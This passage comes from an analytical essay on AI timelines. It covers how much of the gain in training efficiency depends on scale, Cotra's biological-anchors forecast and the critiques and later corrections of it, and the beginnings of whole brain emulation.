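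The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so in a hundredfold gain made of two tenfold steps, each step contributes half. The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure of 22,000. Better data, untested methods or errors in the exponents might explain the gap.

Gains from better algorithms look very different at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade in which Moore's law would give a 32-fold improvement. Organisations with small budgets may therefore have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

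The extrapolation is very long for the evidence behind it. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, so the curves have to hold over roughly another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain would change if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger. With the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the fitted coefficients and changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that method also changes the predictions for models they had trained.

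The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of the training adjustments for each design and found that one layer worked better than two, but a more thorough search might find settings that improve the LSTM's exponent. They also assumed that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022, though for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

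Mixture-of-experts designs, however, may be scale-dependent too. Gundlach and colleagues gave them a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates, one of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. If the gain does depend on scale, then scale accounts for even more of the total.

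Measured efficiency growth depends on the choice of baseline, and bigger experiments would not remove this difficulty. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before, the efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a constant factor of 2. The growing value of the 2022 rebalancing also depends on the baseline, since it compares today's models with ones built to a rule that developers have abandoned. Effective compute has the same problem because it is always measured relative to a base year. It can keep rising relative to the methods of 2012 even while developers make no improvement on the methods they already use.

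Ho finds the explanation persuasive but incomplete. He thinks it extrapolates too far and doubts that it can account for his own guess of 10-fold a year. Capabilities also improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which a scale-dependent method alone cannot explain.

### How much comes from better data

Better training data would explain why models improve at constant compute. Ho thinks Beren Millidge makes the best case for this view. Early developers trained models on largely unsorted web pages. Developers now filter the text, adjust the mix of sources, pay experts to write material, and use strong models to generate examples for particular skills. Surge AI, which supplies such data, reportedly earned over $1 billion in revenue in a year. Companies would be unlikely to pay so much for data that didn't improve their models.

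The size of the effect of better training data is hard to establish. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect it. They cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while a carefully filtered one had a claimed gain of a factor of 10. Loss on a fixed body of text can also fail to reflect the effect, since training on thousands of worked mathematics problems may improve a model's mathematics without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

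*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering data helps when models are trained with little compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A gain measured on small models could therefore become a loss on large ones.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He puts data, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and new kinds of training in separate categories. He thinks the methods that lengthened context windows matter a lot but doesn't know how to express them as a multiple of compute.

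Byrnes also separates out the engineering that keeps chips busy. This can save a lot of money, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot exceed its maximum speed. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company could report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who had already counted the new chips at 60% would then count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that some of this contributed to a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that algorithmic progress runs at about 4-fold a year.

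As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open-source language model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the drop could break down as follows.

| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
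| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the particular hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others as plausible values that multiply to the right total, and he says he is not an expert on training language models. The example still shows that costs can fall a lot even if new learning algorithms contribute only modestly.

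A commenter objected that Byrnes had relied on Gundlach and colleagues' tests of about six innovations, when the field has produced more than 40. The commenter credited one newer optimiser, Muon, with about a twofold gain alone. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study aimed to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023, and that many of the methods the commenter listed came later. So the finding that small innovations contributed little is much better supported for that period than for the years since.

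Whether the improvement comes from data or from learning algorithms matters a lot for a grind argument. Expert-written data fits the growth premise reasonably well, since companies can pay for more of it, but data generated by a stronger model requires training that model first, which again takes compute.

### What it takes to find a better method

A method that is useful only with a great deal of compute can take very little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it.

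About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Nine took negligible computation, in many cases because they rearrange the same mathematics to run faster and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed thousands of chips for a short time.

Barnett estimated how much compute it takes to develop an innovation, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much it saves once developers use it, so their results can both be true even though they seem to conflict. The Transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 352-fold gain at roughly 300 times that much compute. Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, so a new way of rescaling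 signals counts as much as the Transformer. Half of the innovations could easily account for far less than half of the gain, or far more if the Transformer is among them.

Barnett estimates that the experiments Hoffmann and colleagues ran to find the 2022 rebalancing took about 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the Transformer's experiments. Byrnes suggests that researchers took two years to notice the mistake it corrected partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large and because exposing it required many large runs.

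Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute it takes to discover better algorithms. They leave out unpublished failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models, methods that companies kept secret, and everything after pretraining. However, researchers under a strict compute cap would probably have used their compute more carefully. Among innovations that needed a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so discoveries that need little compute may become less common.

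In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested whether small experiments can identify methods that help at scale. They sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which mainly benefit large models, and then trained small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline as the models grew, so a researcher with only the smallest models would have had good reason to abandon them.

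Sanderson and colleagues count the Transformer as compute-dependent, and estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from its original translation results. In one comparison, the best earlier system needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a Transformer matched or beat it with 3.3 × 10^18. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is close, at 77-fold for 2017 compute levels, although translation scores and loss on web text measure different things. The Transformer's advantage was already large at that scale, so its inventors did not need a frontier budget to notice it.

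Forethought argues that more compute should make scale-dependent methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a researcher in 2026 could write a very poor version and still see it beat an LSTM by a wide margin. With a 2017 compute budget, the advantage would be smaller, and bad tuning might hide it. More compute would therefore allow more experiments and also reduce the skill needed to recognise a good idea.

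Some researchers now use compute to generate the ideas too. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 propose changes to the code of other AI models. Their system trains a model with each change, scores it, and gives the results back to GPT-5.5 for its next proposals. One task was to improve the pretraining of a 185-million-parameter language model. To save compute, the system first tried changes on 2% or 5% of the training data, tested promising ones on about 10%, and used the full data only for those that passed.

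A complete run took thousands of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip) and produced 13 successful changes. The best raised accuracy by 2.48% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to about 51.2%. When the researchers used the same total compute to test every proposal on the full data, none succeeded by the same criteria, and the best gain was 0.92%. How they organised the search therefore mattered, as well as how much compute they used.

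These are small refinements to an existing design, much smaller than the change from LSTMs to Transformers. They may also fail to carry over to new problems. In a separate task, the system searched for better reinforcement-learning methods for programming models. The best ones it found solved 23.1% of new problems, slightly fewer than the original method's 23.3%. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, screening on small samples would also reject the methods that only help at scale.

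### What follows for a grind argument

If a few large ideas plus scale produced most of the gain in efficiency, forecasts should not treat efficiency as an independent trend. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that efficiency grows 63% a year relative to the LSTM assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew about twofold a year, half the old exponential rate, the same model would give about 28%. If compute stopped growing, the model would give no growth until someone had another idea. Forethought used an earlier version of the same results, with a larger total gain, to estimate what would have happened if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025. It estimated that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and that almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to Transformers.

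That history does little to help predict when the next large idea will come. Two changes in a decade are too few to establish a rate, and one of them corrected a mistake. Someone who accepts the grind argument can reply that the Transformer will be enough and no further idea of that size is needed, but the efficiency measurements don't test that claim.

If progress came from many small improvements, extrapolation would be much safer, as it was for Moore's law, provided that the number of researchers kept growing. The ablation results are evidence against this explanation for pretraining up to 2023, since the tested improvements were small and partly overlapped. It remains plausible for data, and for post-training, where nobody has measured how much each improvement contributed.

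If more compute makes new ideas possible to find, developers can get some of their insights by spending more on compute, as a grind argument requires. But a slowdown in compute would then delay discoveries as well as the training runs that use them. Past rates of algorithmic progress would also be a weaker guide to future ones, because nobody knows how many useful methods first become visible at 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP. Forethought notes that there could be more than before, or fewer. The 2022 rebalancing is good evidence that some discoveries need large experiments, but the Transformer, which saved far more compute, came from a project that used eight chips.

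Scale-dependence also weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If past efficiency gains came largely from bigger training runs, then estimates that attribute all of those gains to researchers overstate what a million automated researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Ho now considers such an explosion less likely, though still possible. Automated researchers might find methods that work well at existing scales, or build better training data, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence of how far either approach could go.

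## How a computing requirement becomes a date for AI

To get a date from a grind argument, a forecaster needs three numbers: C, the compute of today's largest training run; R, the compute that AGI would require; and g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The wait in years is

t = log(R/C) / log(g)

R and g are hard to choose. The fullest attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages written at Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that without matching humans at everything, but many later writers have treated her forecast as one for AGI. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it.

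### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody knows R, so Cotra estimated it from six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might be close to R. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | What the training requirement resembles | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
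| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
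| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 32 years. xAI used about 500 times as much to train Grok 4. Cotra's median is 10,000 times the brain's total. One reason she gave for going higher is that machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. Another is that a low figure would have made DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar a likely candidate for transformative AI.

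For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems, but rerunning evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in.

### Horizon length

For the other four anchors, Cotra used a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is about three or four words.
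- H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to judge whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters. K and α come from scaling laws, and K × P^α gives the number of such judgements that training requires.

She set F at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought the designs of 2020 were somewhat cruder than biology. To get P, she estimated that a network uses each parameter for 1 to 100 FLOP per pass and makes 0.1 to 10 passes per second. A model running at that speed would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

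H was her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any value from one second to several years plausible, and the computing requirement is proportional to H. Suppose training takes 10^14 judgements, roughly the number that the medium-horizon median implies. If each judgement takes one second of experience, training requires 10^30 FLOP. If each takes an hour, it requires 3.6 × 10^33 FLOP, and if each takes a year, about 3 × 10^37.

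A model that learns to predict text can find out after every word whether it was right. Cotra expected that such short-horizon training could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and routine programming. In July 2020 she suggested improving code-writing models by rewarding code that runs and passes its tests, which is close to what developers now do. She gave most of the weight to longer horizons because transformative work might require abilities that natural selection had shaped over generations lasting many years. But people learning to run a company get much of their feedback within hours or days, and nobody knows how to break such a job down into its separate feedback loops.

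Horizon length is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a finished system can complete. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, seems to confuse them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He argues that the anchor measured in seconds must be wrong because systems already handle tasks of several hours without being AGI. But developers trained those systems largely on predicting the next token. If training with feedback after very short intervals produces a model that can work for hours, that is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because a model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets feedback has a horizon of about half an hour, at the low end of the medium range.

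### When somebody can afford it

Cotra expected a rapid rise in spending until 2025 and slower growth afterwards, with a limit on each input.

| Input | Growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025 | 1% of the largest economy's annual output |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | About a million times the starting level |
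| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 100 to 100,000 times the 2020 level, depending on the anchor |

For the medium-horizon anchor, these rates multiply to about 2.6-fold a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.41). The full calculation gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that this had been close to her overall view at the time.

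The limits on growth strongly affect the later dates. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute had grown 2.6-fold a year from that level without limit, it would have reached even the evolution anchor's median by about 2063. Much of the 22% chance of no transformative AI this century therefore comes from the assumption that growth is limited, and most of the rest comes from the 10% she kept back.

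### Where a new idea could enter

Cotra asks how much compute AI would need with the methods of 2020, and treats missing insights as a need for more compute, since developers who lack a crucial idea need more compute to do without it. The evolution anchor is the most extreme case, because evolution produced human intelligence by blind search. According to Epoch AI's summary, training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route, so the estimated date could be read as a soft upper bound.

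Cotra distinguished two kinds of algorithmic progress. Her model represents steady improvements as a halving time for the compute requirement, but this cannot capture a breakthrough that makes a practically impossible problem feasible. The 10% probability she reserved allows for the possibility that the methods of 2020 would need far more compute than any anchor suggests, but it doesn't predict when a better method would arrive. She warned that the model probably underestimates the chance of transformative AI by later dates, because researchers would have found other routes to it by then.

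Ideas can be converted into compute only if enough compute can make up for any missing idea. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, questioned this in the discussion beneath *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critique of Cotra's report. She argued that if an old method stops improving at some scale, no realistic amount of compute will let it match a newer one. She asked whether support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, could match modern image recognition given the same data and any amount of compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods. He said Cotra put the probability of this at 50%.

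### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, rejected the method itself. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently, so the power one needs is not a useful guide to the power the other needs. Yudkowsky thought that the computation in a brain, or in the whole of evolution, likewise does not determine how much an undiscovered method will need.

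Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would probably arrive before the 2050s, because either existing methods would get there sooner than Cotra expected, or researchers would spend the intervening decades looking for new ones and probably find them. This argument implies that Cotra's estimate was too late, but it doesn't provide a better date. Yudkowsky didn't think anybody could calculate one.

The subtitle of Yudkowsky's essay calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works", but critics disputed the track record he cited. Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010. Paul Christiano replied that this was probably a misreading, and that Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain before 2010 and a $1,000 computer with that power by 2030. Kokotajlo checked the book and found a forecast that personal computers would reach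 human-equivalent computing power within 40 years, or by about 2028. If Christiano and Kokotajlo are right, Moravec's method has not clearly failed yet.

Yudkowsky also suspected that such forecasts always put AGI about 30 years ahead. Alexander's earlier account of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (2022), paraphrases him as expecting another 30-year estimate two years before the end of the world. It also gives the other side's reply, that Cotra's method would still have pointed to around 2050 if someone had applied it several years earlier. The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected tended instead to move later as time passed. A real extrapolation should keep giving about the same date, although that date can still be wrong.

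Carl Shulman, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, defended the focus on compute. He argued that over the history of AI, compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so compute more likely explained most of the change. Kosoy objected that labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so even a constant number of researchers would keep improving them and could contribute a great deal.

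Christiano used chess to compare the contributions of hardware and software. With a modern program, a player could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old program, the cost would have fallen by far more than a factor of 1,000, so by this measure hardware contributed more. But the old program could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, which makes software look much more important. The relative contributions depend on the level of performance chosen, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues compared language models.

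Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. The title of another of his posts summarises his view: *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. This answers part of the objection, because a brute-force estimate can be informative about how late AGI might be even if its inventors use some other method. It is a weaker defence of the 2050 median, since a median is a central estimate and readers naturally took it as one.

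### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

One forecast anticipated the importance of scale but gave a date that now looks about twenty years too late. In a 2026 review, Alexander attributes the error mostly to algorithmic progress.

A simple illustration, not Cotra's own, shows how much the date depends on the growth rate. Suppose that AGI needs 10^35 FLOP of effective compute, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020.

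| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.6 times | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

An error in the requirement, R, matters less than an error in the growth rate. If R is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by two and a half years at the slowest growth rate and by one year at the fastest. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed to close the whole gap. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 13 years to cover at 2.5-fold annual growth but about five at 10.7-fold.

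Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, while the real figure was 10.7. He took the 10.7 from John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, since Alexander also gives it as Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone. Crox's figure for Davidson's model is about 2.5, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.2 and 2.6. The illustration also supports the lower figure, because 2.5-fold growth gives a date of 2050 and 3.6-fold growth does not.

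Cotra's rates for spending and chip prices together imply that physical compute grows about 1.87-fold a year. If those rates stay the same and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year and the date is 2036. Getting to 2032 also requires faster growth in physical compute. So algorithmic progress was the largest error, as Alexander says, but correcting it alone removes only about three-quarters of the delay.

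Cotra took her rate mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute requirement halved every 16 months. She slowed it to a halving every two years or more, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Four years later, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving every eight months for language models, twice the rate Cotra had started from before she slowed it.

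Raising the assumed rate of efficiency improvement would also have meant raising the limits on total improvement. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra allowed efficiency to improve by a factor of 1,000 at most. If efficiency tripled every year, it would reach that limit in a little over six years, by about 2026. If physical compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach the medium-horizon median in about 2035 with the limit and in 2031 without it.

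Training compute has exceeded some projections. Epoch AI once simulated future training runs and projected that the largest in 2025 would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper end of its two-standard-deviation range was near 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Davidson's model and Crox's correction

Tom Davidson's 2023 Takeoff Speeds model kept Cotra's approach to the computing requirement and added a feedback loop. As AI systems take over research tasks, they speed up work on algorithms and chips, which produces better systems. Davidson measured capability by the share of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could readily do. He estimated that going from 1% to 20% of tasks would take a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% would take a further 10,000-fold increase. Alexander gives the model's median date for AGI as 2043,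 ten years before the date he gives for Cotra's model. Crox, using the interactive version, started from full automation of the economy in about 2040.

Crox then raised the assumed growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year and cut the compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
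| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's overall forecast, the mean of several scenarios, was 2030. Alexander presents it as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but about half of the change comes from Crox's judgement of how useful AI already was. Crox guessed that the systems of late 2024, at around 10^27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which on Davidson's scale put them a little over five orders of magnitude short of doing everything.

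Some evidence supports that judgement. On METR's research-engineering tests, the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers who had worked for four hours. But nobody has measured what share of AI research such tests represent, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. The exact share matters less than Davidson's assumption about the distance from 1% to 100%. In Crox's conservative scenario, that distance is eight orders of magnitude instead of six, inputs grow more slowly, and the resulting date is the mid-2030s. In his aggressive scenario, AI does every task by the end of 2026, which already looks too early.

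The growth figures also implicitly assume that AI will take over much of the research work. To make Davidson's model reproduce a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, Crox had to let research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, and staff numbers cannot grow that fast for long. The inputs had to grow this much because each doubling of them yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency in that model (2.4^1.25 is about 3).

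### Whether the correction vindicates the method

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one badly estimated parameter ruined the result. With better inputs, the method would have given a date close to those many forecasters now favour. He also thinks the choice of anchors mattered little, because the extreme ones cancel out. If a forecaster keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the date barely changes.

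One critic of his review, writing in 2026, replied that this agreement proves very little. Rough estimates work when every factor is approximately right. If someone multiplies five factors that are each typically off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. But if one factor has no connection with reality, the result has none either. The critic compared Cotra's averaging to a growth forecast that assigns a 10% probability to the return of Christ and 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. The two extremes might cancel, but they would make a prime minister doubt the middle 80% as well.

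The comparison is unfair to some of the anchors. The medium-horizon estimate comes from scaling laws and a considered figure for the brain, and it would be worth examining even without Cotra's discussion of nematodes. But the critic's logic is right, because many different pairs of R and g give 2030. Crox's version reaches that date with a requirement thousands of times lower than Davidson's, based on current AI systems instead of brains. Agreement with current opinion also doesn't show that a forecast is correct, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

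Cotra's model can give very different dates depending on the values chosen for its parameters. Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he found most plausible and getting a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people generally fit models to what they already believe. In 2022, Cotra made several changes to the model and moved her own median to about 2040, mostly after further thought and discussion rather than in response to events. Alexander considered whether social pressure had shaped Cotra's original date and came to doubt it, because she had very few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from.

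Some readers, including the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, had spotted the weakness early. Nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate structure depended on one or two assumptions, above all that Moore's law would continue, since enough growth in compute will eventually reach any anchor. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks the worry about Moore's law was misplaced but the criticism of the algorithmic forecast was right.

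Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified a related fault in Cotra's model, which gave the requirement a wide probability distribution but used single numbers for growth rates. In the twelve-order illustration, not knowing whether growth will be 2.5-fold or 10.7-fold a year makes the date uncertain by 18 years, even if the requirement is known exactly. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Using distributions for the growth rates would have raised the probability of an early date, and a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown her which parameter to research.

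### What later forecasters kept

Epoch AI's direct approach also estimates a compute requirement, but derives it from language models instead of brains. It uses the reducible error in a scaling law to measure how much a model's text differs from human text. The smaller the difference, the more text a judge needs to tell the two apart. A model that can pass for a human expert over the length of a whole scientific paper could presumably do the work of writing one.

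To reach odds of 20 to 1, an ideal judge needs a number of tokens equal to about 3 divided by the model's reducible error, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The published Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a reducible error of 0.247, so the judge needs about 12 tokens. To go undetected for 100 tokens, a model needs an error of 0.03, which takes about 10^30 FLOP by the same formula. For 1,000 tokens, it needs 0.003, which takes nearly 10^37. Human judges are much worse than ideal ones, so fooling people should take less compute. But the result depends heavily on how long the imitation must last, and it is subject to the problems of extrapolating the formula far beyond the models used to fit it.

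Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a way to automate reasoning that needs less compute than imitating people. It also lowered the probability of small compute requirements because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Epoch AI's later GATE model adds research automation, as Davidson's model did.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places Cotra, Davidson and GATE in a line of work that begins with Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s based on the brain's operations per second, without estimating training compute. If AGI arrives by 2030, their cruder method will have produced a more accurate date than Cotra's, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a method by one date.

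The AI Futures Project's models start from METR's time horizon, which replaces the biological threshold with a length of task. According to Alexander, the team guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest when it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. Going from a working day to a working month takes 4.4 doublings, which is 31 months at METR's long-run pace of one every seven months and 22 months at one every five. A forecaster using this method doesn't need to know how much compute a brain uses, but does need to know what length of task is enough for self-improvement and whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real research.

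Alexander puts the main discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expect existing methods to fail. Crox's date of 2030 is near the early end, and Whitfill and colleagues' date for month-long tasks, 2033, is only slightly later. Sutton relies much less on input trends, but his even chance of human-level AI by the early 2040s is within the same range. Forecasts therefore overlap despite disagreement about missing ideas.

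Forecasts based on inputs also have to account for the possibility that the inputs won't keep growing as fast. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so another advance as large as the one since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years instead of about six. At 3.6-fold annual growth, one more order of magnitude of physical compute takes 1.8 years. After such a slowdown, it would take five to seven. A developer who was two orders of magnitude short in 2029 would then need more than a decade to close the gap with compute alone. Someone who accepts both the fast growth of recent years and the predicted slowdown should therefore expect AGI either fairly soon or, quite possibly, decades later.

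## Whole brain emulation and the computing power it would need

Whole brain emulation is a plan for building a mind without knowing how minds work. If engineers could scan a brain in enough detail and run an accurate model of it, the model should think as the original did.

Armstrong and Sotala counted whole brain emulation among the few convincing grind arguments and noted that it produces testable predictions along the way. They left a full analysis to a later paper, but the five predictions that Armstrong and colleagues examined in 2014 did not include emulation. Armstrong belonged to the Oxford institute that produced the main plan for emulation, and he had commented on a draft of that plan.

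That plan is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that grew out of a 2007 workshop. They argued that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas nobody can measure how far AI research is from success.

### Copying without understanding

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old games console imitates the console's processor and memory so that the old games can run on a new machine. The programmer has to understand the console but not the games. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed treating the brain the same way. They would need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes. If rhythms of activity across the brain turn out to matter for thought, an accurate model of the parts will produce those rhythms even if its builders don't know what they are for.

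*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it didn't.

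### From a preserved brain to a running model

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | A preserved brain | Images of all its tissue | Detail down to about 5 nanometres, very few lost slices |
| Translation | The images | A database of cells, connections and their properties | Automatic tracing, and a way to infer function from appearance |
| Simulation | The database | The activity of the modelled brain | Memory, processing speed and fast links between processors |
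| Body and environment | Signals to the muscles | Signals from the senses | Roughly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s |

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes had achieved this by 2008. Technicians harden the tissue, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick and image each slice. Some machines shave layers off a block and destroy each one after imaging it, so they must record everything in full detail the first time. A prototype at Harvard instead collected the slices on a long tape, so researchers could scan them coarsely and then return to the parts that needed a closer look.

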